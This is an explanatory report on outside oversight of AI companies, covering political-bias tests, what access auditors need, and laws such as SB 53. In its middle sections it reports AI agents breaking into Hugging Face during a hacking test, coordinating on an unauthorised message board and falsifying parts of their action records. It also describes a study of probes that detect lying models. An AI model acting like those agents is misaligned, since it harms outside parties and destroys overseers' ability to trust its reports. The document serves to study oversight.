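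In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) but ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). A Claude model did the main scoring, which is a weakness, but Anthropic released the prompts and scoring instructions so that others could repeat the test with a different scorer. The test measured how evenly a model helps people with opposing views. It did not check for unprompted abuse, so Grok's high score does not excuse its behaviour in July.

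In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It looked for faults such as presenting only one side or stating a political opinion as the model's own. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), OpenAI reported that its newest model showed 30% less bias than earlier ones and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of bias. The Media Research Center replied that other studies still found a lot of bias.

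Both could be right, because OpenAI's second figure covers all conversations, including those about recipes and computer code. If, for example, one reply in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would equal 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also decided what counted as a sign of bias.

Independent researchers have tested chatbots in other ways. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested leading chatbots in February and March 2026 with questionnaires for Danish election candidates, and concluded that people should not use the chatbots for political advice. Questionnaires make it easy to compare a chatbot with real parties. But Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cautions that political quizzes oversimplify complicated views, and few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire.

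Composite scores are even harder to use. Forum AI reported that chatbots' election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government. Readers can't tell from that figure how many answers were biased and how many merely cited a poor source.

Mirrored pairs make it simple to check whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose a group tests 100 pairs, and the model refuses only the left-leaning version in 12 and only the right-leaning version in 4. It treats both versions alike in the other 84, so those give no evidence about which side it favours. An exact sign test uses the remaining 16, each of which would be equally likely to go either way if the model had no lean.

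The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 2,517 in 65,536, or 3.8%. A lean in the other direction would also have counted as bias, so the group doubles that figure and gets a *p*-value of about 0.08. The group can't rule out chance at the usual 5% level, even though a newspaper could truthfully report in a headline that the model refused the left three times as often as the right. If the group tested 200 independent pairs and found the same proportions, 24 against 8, the *p*-value would be about 0.007.

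The calculation assumes that the group planned only one comparison. If it tests ten unbiased models at the 5% level and publishes only the worst result, it has up to a 40% chance of wrongly finding bias in at least one. The calculation also assumes that the two requests in each pair are equivalent. Requests to argue for higher taxes and for lower taxes are close enough. Requests to argue that Democrats stole the 2020 election and that Republicans stole the 2024 one are less suitable, despite looking symmetrical, because a model should judge each claim on the evidence. Many false claims also have no equivalent on the other side.

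### Safeguards against partisan use

Publishing the prompts, the complete answers and the scoring rules is the easiest protection. It doesn't stop a group from choosing loaded questions, but it lets opponents see them. Anyone who read the request to rank presidents on antisemitism could see that it proved little. Publishing Grok's instructions, as xAI did, helped in the same way. After the July posts, outsiders could see that the company had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, and that the company then removed that instruction.

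A group should also write the mirrored version of each question before it sees any answers, and report the result whichever side it favours. This is hard for an organisation whose donors expect a particular conclusion, but the Media Research Center and Media Matters could both do it without giving up their politics. Their results would be much harder to dismiss if they sometimes reflected badly on their own side.

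Panels with members from both parties are most useful for judging tone and fairness, which have no answer key. The scorers should not know which model wrote an answer, and the group running the panel should publish how often Republicans and Democrats disagreed. When both sides call an answer slanted, that is stronger evidence of bias than when only the offended side objects. Panels are a poor way to settle facts, because members may split along party lines over something that is true. The two parties also don't represent everybody.

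Disclosing funders helps readers judge motives, but only somewhat. *The Washington Post* disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI and then published results that were bad for OpenAI's model. The Media Research Center is open about its aims, while the Center for American Rights calls itself nonpartisan. American law generally lets both keep their donors' names private. Even with those names, readers could not detect a biased question that a group's staff wrote out of conviction.

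None of these measures stops an official from pursuing only the complaints he likes. The news distortion policy already required strong evidence, yet Carr could keep the CBS case open while Paramount waited for his agency's approval. That would be harder if the agency had to decide each complaint by a deadline and give written reasons that a court could review. ABC did get a court to intervene, but this came seven months after the FCC's order and required a lawsuit that Disney could easily afford. The owner of a single local station might have found it cheaper to drop the programme.

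## What access outside testers need to AI models

Anyone with an ordinary account can run a mirrored-prompt test. The replies can show that a chatbot favours one side, but not why, or how often it does so in real conversations. To learn either, a tester needs information that the company controls.

### What each level of access can reveal

Most watchdog groups can test the consumer app. This gives them black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Using the app is the only way to test crisis banners, age checks and alerts to parents. The company reveals no secrets, since every customer has the same access, so its main worry is embarrassment. But the work is slow because staff usually have to type each conversation by hand.

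The API is also a black box, but a program can send thousands of requests through it, which makes it better for finding rare faults and comparing models. It also poses more risk to companies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used API access to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data, train cheaper imitations and find ways around its safeguards. A company can't easily tell whether thousands of systematic requests come from a watchdog or a competitor.

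Some APIs also show output probabilities, which are the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word, or part of a word, before choosing one. Suppose a chatbot, asked on which day voter registration closes, gives 60% to "Monday", which is right, and 40% to "Friday". A tester who asks once will probably see the right answer and miss the fault unless the API shows the probabilities. But the probabilities can also help a rival copy part of a model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to recover one layer from each of two of OpenAI's smaller models.

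White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's internal values as well as its outputs. These values are the numbers that each layer of the model computes from the previous layer's, and they can hold information that the reply doesn't reveal. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, and a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the exercise doesn't show how much the internal values contributed. Companies guard the weights closely because they fear theft.

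Usage logs record what customers asked and what the model did. With access to them, outside testers could measure real failure rates, which they can't do with invented users. Companies have a good reason to withhold the logs, which is to protect their customers' privacy, and a more self-interested one, which is to avoid giving evidence to people who might sue them. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to unpublished data, but only from very large platforms and search engines.

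Company documents and interviews with staff can show what managers knew before a launch and whether they ignored a failed test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes interviewing everyone involved, from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. The researchers tried this method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool, and found problems specific to each. They did not try to show that better procedures lead to a better product, so good records would not prove that a chatbot is safe. Internal documents also contain the trade secrets and awkward admissions that a company most wants to keep private.

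### Three simulated audits

Companies and their critics mostly argue about access to the model. Goyal and colleagues compared the value of that access with the value of computing power and data (the number of queries an auditor can put to the model), which auditors also need.

They simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and measured how well it did with different combinations of resources. They used the probe's size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to represent computing power. They varied access by starting with the model's final output, then adding its raw score or word probabilities, and then adding its internal layers one at a time, from the output back towards the input. They ran every combination 64 times to allow for chance.

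| What the probe had to find | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in treatment between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Responses the developer had swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Lies | 4 language models | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 |

The first audit measured fairness in classifiers that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues used artificial data to train classifiers with a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on another 253.

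Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internal layers. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A bigger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while access to the internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs has nearly everything needed to measure it. A civil rights group testing an AI system for discrimination should therefore probably ask for more queries before asking for access to the model's internal layers.

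The second audit tested whether an auditor could catch a cheating developer. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues chose the other case so that the model's response to it was the opposite of the real answer, with about the same apparent confidence.

The probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.7, though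 it includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

This kind of cheating is mainly a danger when the company supplies the evidence, as Meta did when it gave Guidehouse the totals for its housing advertisements. A watchdog that uses an ordinary account gets replies directly from the product, so the company would have to recognise the tester before it could cheat.

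The third audit looked for lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. It used conversations from an existing collection called Liars' Bench. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a separate instruction, which the probe did not receive, told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

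A little internal access helped a lot here. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With all 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the text of the reply alone, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

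The probes were much worse at recognising kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With all the data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. Watchdogs should therefore be wary when a company offers a lie detector's score as proof that its model is honest.

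### Exchanging one resource for another

If two combinations of resources produce equally good audits, an auditor can trade some of one resource for more of another. Goyal and colleagues work out how much of one resource makes up for a loss of another by drawing contour lines through all the combinations that give the same score.

For lie detection, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for a lack of internal access. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no internal access scored 0.90, while one with 100 conversations and a single internal layer scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 conversations and one layer scored 0.98. The exception was Mistral, where more data could replace the missing layers. In the manipulation audit, no amount of data or computing power could help a probe that saw only the final answers.

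These rates could help auditors negotiate. A company that refuses to expose its model's internal values might agree to provide many more free queries instead. An auditor testing for fairness would lose little by accepting, but the trade would be a bad one if the audit were meant to catch the company cheating.

The exact rates are unlikely to apply to commercial chatbots. The classifiers in the first two audits took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters, compared with 24 billion in the smallest of the language models. The third audit used much more realistic models, but only one main type of lie, and the companies that made those models had already released their weights. The contour lines also show the best of the 64 runs, chosen using the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

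"Computing power" here also covers only part of a watchdog's costs. A laptop could run a probe with 200,000 parameters, so a group that tests a commercial model will usually spend far more on queries and on people or software to read the replies than on computing power. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of usage logs or company documents, although they suggest extending their method to both.

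### Who controls the means of testing

A company that gives a group free queries can later withdraw them. Adan and colleagues therefore separate control over a test's design from control over the money, computers, data and model access needed to run it. They examined twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025 and asked who held each kind of control.

In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and all or most of the design. For a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients. Ten clinicians and researchers at African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but the analysis took place in Spain. The whole study ran on one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of hardware does not explain why the analysis was done there.

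In other projects, African researchers designed the test but needed companies' support to run it. For the Uhura project, the research community Masakhane translated two English tests into six African languages and examined models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team published its results independently, but either company could have ended the team's access to its models. Another project, IrokoBench, was supported by five short-term sources.

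Only two projects earned a high rating for independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on powerful processors. A group at South African universities used its own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. These examples suggest that independence can be inexpensive, but neither team was testing a company's closed chatbot. Sunbird trained its own speech recognition models, and the South African group adapted existing language models, so neither needed the continuing goodwill of a company it was judging. A watchdog that tests ChatGPT does need that goodwill, much as the Uhura team did, even if it pays for its own account.

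Adan and colleagues found that projects with control over design alone never had more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

They found a similar division of labour among governments. Between November 2024 and July 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes ran three joint tests. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three, and the leading institutes ran the main tests and built the analysis tools. Kenya marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise. In the third, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Money does not fully explain the pattern, because there is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model in any exercise. Kenya and Canada may have preferred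 their roles, and the published reports may leave out some of their work.

In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the model doing the scoring. In most risk categories, they disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the leading institutes controlled the scoring. An advocacy group that accepts an invitation to contribute questions to a company's own test could likewise have no control over the scoring, even if it is well placed to notice mistakes.

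### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI later let three researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the inquiry as well as its findings.

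The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the breach. The agreement excluded several questions that matter more for preventing another breach, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

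Within those limits, the researchers saw far more than any watchdog with an API account could. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified small parts of the actions shown.

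Access also improved during the inquiry. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied only about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out in drafts that their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set of records.

The investigators could not question the model that had driven about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same again.

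OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 directly in the public version. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers cannot check it themselves.

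METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse most of them. About 5% of the agents under investigation had been running on the same model. METR says it did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. A watchdog would need such credits to do the work in the same way, and relying on them makes it dependent on the company it is investigating.

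METR's researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They say this affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A group that relies on invitations has a reason to be polite even when nobody pays it, which is a mild form of company capture.

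Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation of the breach. That is a slight overstatement, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But OpenAI chose those advisers too. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes and does not need an airline's permission to do so.

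### Account bans and safe harbours

Groups that a company has not invited to test its model have to work under its terms of service. OpenAI's December 2024 terms, for instance, forbid users from extracting replies automatically or bypassing safety measures, and require them to give accurate details when they open an account. A group that poses as a 13-year-old or tests whether a simple trick gets past a refusal could easily break these terms. The company can then close the group's account, and might also sue, as X sued CCDH.

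Companies have banned researchers before. Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University team that studied its political advertising. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce recognisable frames from films. A ban can end a study or destroy work already done. Some of Common Sense Media's test accounts had weeks of conversations behind them, and a group that lost such accounts would have to start again.

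A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer both protections. A promise not to sue protects researchers much less if the company can still close their accounts. One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, and giving people who lose their accounts a proper way to appeal.

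*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends narrower safe harbours, which developers and lawmakers would offer only to people who follow established best practices. It also warns against leaving a gap in legal liability. Some conditions are necessary, since a company should not have to tolerate someone who steals customers' data in the name of research. But whoever defines "best practices" could exclude a small advocacy group, especially one whose own staff score the results. A safe harbour also covers only how a group collects evidence, so X could still have accused Media Matters of publishing something false.

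What developers offer now is mostly free or discounted use of their products. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published terms of the main programmes as they stood in December 2025:

| Company | What it offers | How long it lasts | Rules on publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researcher Access Program | One project; length undisclosed; researchers reapply | Undisclosed; usage policy applies |
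| Anthropic | External Researcher Access Program | One project; researchers reapply | Undisclosed; usage policy applies |
| Google | Research credits and academic programmes | Credits expire each cycle; researchers compete for more | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing credits | Length of the agreement; researchers reapply | Undisclosed |
| Amazon Web Services | Research credits | 12 months; researchers compete for more | Undisclosed |

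No programme renewed automatically. This is a particular problem for a watchdog, because its credits may have run out by the time it needs to retest a fix, and the company has a motive not to provide more. OpenAI and Anthropic also continued to apply their usage policies, so researchers in their programmes could still be barred from doing what a test required.

Both companies have separately promised not to take legal action against people who find and report security flaws in good faith. But they wrote those promises mainly with conventional hacking in mind, so a group that finds a chatbot giving children dangerous advice can't safely assume it is covered.

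### A few trusted auditors or many outsiders

Most watchdogs will never see a model's internal values or a company's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving that access to a small profession of expert auditors, who would examine the whole company, not just its public products. They would interview staff and inspect training processes, governance records and the model's internals. To protect secrets, some auditors might read sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

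The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the proposal sets as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Audit findings would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, and watchdogs could usefully adopt the same rule for their own reports on chatbots.

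AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access, but they still choose who gets it and negotiate over what those evaluators may say. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that, in private talks, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to another.

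That fear is reasonable, but the proposed remedies have drawbacks. Barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time would make it harder to compare companies, because so few people are qualified. Having a company's employees watch the evaluators at work might discourage other staff from speaking freely. Redactions are also a problem. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the details a company considers secret can be the same ones that show how risky a model is.

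Both companies disputed parts of this account. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

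AI companies can refuse access even to a government body. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that more than 100 AI experts signed a public letter the same month calling for more independent oversight of the leading companies.

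Outside groups are more independent of the company. CCDH could choose its questions and write its report without OpenAI's approval. Outside groups also test the product that customers use, while an auditor who relies on the company's records may receive an altered or selective set. But outsiders can't measure how often a fault occurs in private conversations, and they may misjudge its cause.

The two kinds of access are most useful when applied to the same dispute. For example, Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagreed about how reliably ChatGPT offers teenagers a crisis hotline. An auditor with access to the logs could settle most of this dispute by applying Common Sense Media's definition to a random sample of real conversations, as long as OpenAI could not choose the sample or stop the auditor from publishing the result.

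## Proposals for a formal watchdog role

A sample of real conversations could settle the argument over ChatGPT's crisis referrals, but nobody would have to act on the result. Broadcasters' critics had more power after the WLBT ruling gave audiences standing, because the FCC then had to rule on their petitions. Since 2022, lawmakers in Europe and California have created several weaker versions of that right. Some cover only online platforms, and none lets a watchdog put a company's whole business at risk.

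### Trusted flaggers and super-complaints

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can appoint an organisation as a trusted flagger. The organisation must be expert at finding illegal content, independent of the platforms, accurate and objective. Platforms must give its reports priority, though they don't have to agree with them. Each year, the flagger must publish how many reports it made and what platforms did about them. The regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger that makes too many mistakes.

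Regulators have appointed dozens of flaggers, and not all of them are watchdogs. One of the first was a Finnish anti-piracy centre. Germany has appointed an association of online retailers as well as HateAid, which helps victims of online abuse.

The flagger role is a poor fit for AI models because a flagger reports one item at a time. A flagger could have asked X to take down Grok's picture of a schoolgirl in a bikini, and X might have acted faster than it did, but the report would not have obliged X to change Grok. A private chatbot conversation also leaves no public post to report.

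A super-complaint deals with a pattern of harm. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, an eligible organisation can complain to Ofcom that a feature of online services or a company's conduct poses a material risk of significant harm or seriously restricts free expression. Ofcom must publish a response explaining its decision, though it doesn't have to open an investigation. The FTC doesn't have to explain how it handles a coalition's complaint about chatbots posing as therapists.

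To bring a complaint to Ofcom, a group must represent users or the public, be independent of the companies Ofcom regulates, and regularly contribute to public debate on online safety as an expert. Ofcom can accept a complaint about a single company only if the complaint is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. This could be an obstacle for watchdogs, which mostly test one product at a time, although a complaint about ChatGPT would probably qualify because it has so many users. A more basic problem is that Parliament wrote the 2023 Act for search engines and services where users share content with each other. The Act might not cover a chatbot that only talks privately with its user and doesn't search the web.

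Groups could not use the procedure until 31 December 2025, so the better evidence comes from British consumer law, which has had super-complaints for more than twenty years. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which lenders sold with loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it. The Office of Fair Trading had 90 days to respond, and it opened a market study. The Competition Commission eventually banned lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. Although the first official response was quick, the ban took effect only in 2012, more than six years after the complaint. An AI company would replace its model many times in that period.

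### Complaints and advice under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Only companies that build on these models have a specific right under the Act to complain to the office. A watchdog can still write to it, but has no special right to an answer. According to the European Commission, the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, so complaints have had little time to achieve anything.

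Watchdogs could also get less help from the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. In 2026 the EU's institutions were negotiating the AI Omnibus, a set of changes to the AI Act. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which dozens of groups signed, warned that the changes would restrict the rights bodies' power to request documents directly from companies.

The Act gives civil society a formal place on its Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. Applications closed in September 2025, and for months the Commission did not announce the members. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals protested to the head of the AI Office in a letter that Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They wrote that many discussions were taking place mainly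 between the office and the Board, and that contributing often required contacts and experience in Brussels, which groups working with the people most at risk from AI tended to lack.

The Commission appointed 174 members to the forum on 1 June, according to the announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The forum was due to meet for the first time on 19 June, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency. The number of applications, more than 700, may explain some of the delay, but not the lack of information. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) lists what the forum missed in the meantime, including work on the guidelines for high-risk systems and the negotiations on the AI Omnibus. ECNL, a non-profit law centre, coordinated the April letter and now has a staff member on the forum.

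ECNL also objects that only 36 members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The figure doesn't show whether the Commission achieved that balance, because academics may count as non-commercial without appearing among the 36, and trade associations can also be non-profits.

More seats on the Advisory Forum might not make much difference. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the forum prepares opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and has to meet only twice a year. The Commission must consult it when requesting technical standards, which could matter a good deal because companies can use those standards to show that they comply with the Act. But the Commission can ignore the advice. In early July the members had not yet agreed on their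 rules of procedure or chosen their chairs.

### What SB 53 lets outsiders check

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives watchdogs a document to check, but not a seat in the oversight process or a right to an answer. It applies most strictly to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

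*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices and then checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But checking takes staff, and in February California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

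Watchdogs had already started this kind of checking. In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy, then broke it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, had spotted the breach. The policy ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK, and this one lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to coding models. AI Lab Watch needed only xAI's own policy and figure to find the breach, not access to the model. SB 53 did not yet apply, so xAI risked only its reputation.

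### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, one of the small groups OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, made an early attempt to use the new law in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required a model with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

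OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In the safety report released with the model, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but acknowledged in the report that it had no robust test for it and was relying on substitutes.

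OpenAI deserves some credit for stating its interpretation openly. But the timing is a problem, because a company that can clarify its rules on the day it releases a model can usually interpret them so that the release complies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another group OpenAI had subpoenaed, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Nolan (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company may have broken its own limits. In the same report, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in makes the same defence much harder to use for newer models, though it doesn't prove the February allegation, which concerned an older one.

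The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

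OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed all three models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "Critical", the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had exposed.

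This allegation is stronger than the February one because it depends much less on interpretation. Anyone can look for the tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but that would not fully answer the complaint, since SB 53 requires a published summary of the results.

Neither allegation has led to a publicly known penalty. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In August Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on 29 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The breach is enough to explain both steps, so they do not show that he accepted the Midas Project's arguments. If California had a procedure like the British super-complaint, he would have had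 to respond publicly to those arguments.

The penalties are also small. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion.

Companies can also avoid violations by promising less. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with it and left its more detailed safety policy voluntary. A watchdog can use the law to hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, but only the press to hold it to the voluntary policy. Gallagher would rather have an independent body write the standards, as one does for American company accounts. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define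 the best standards. This is a fair objection to putting technical details in a statute, but a weaker one to having a specialist body set them, because it can revise them.

The law may get stricter. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive at another AI company who thought the change could improve safety but also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow down AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

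### Who would do the work, and who would pay

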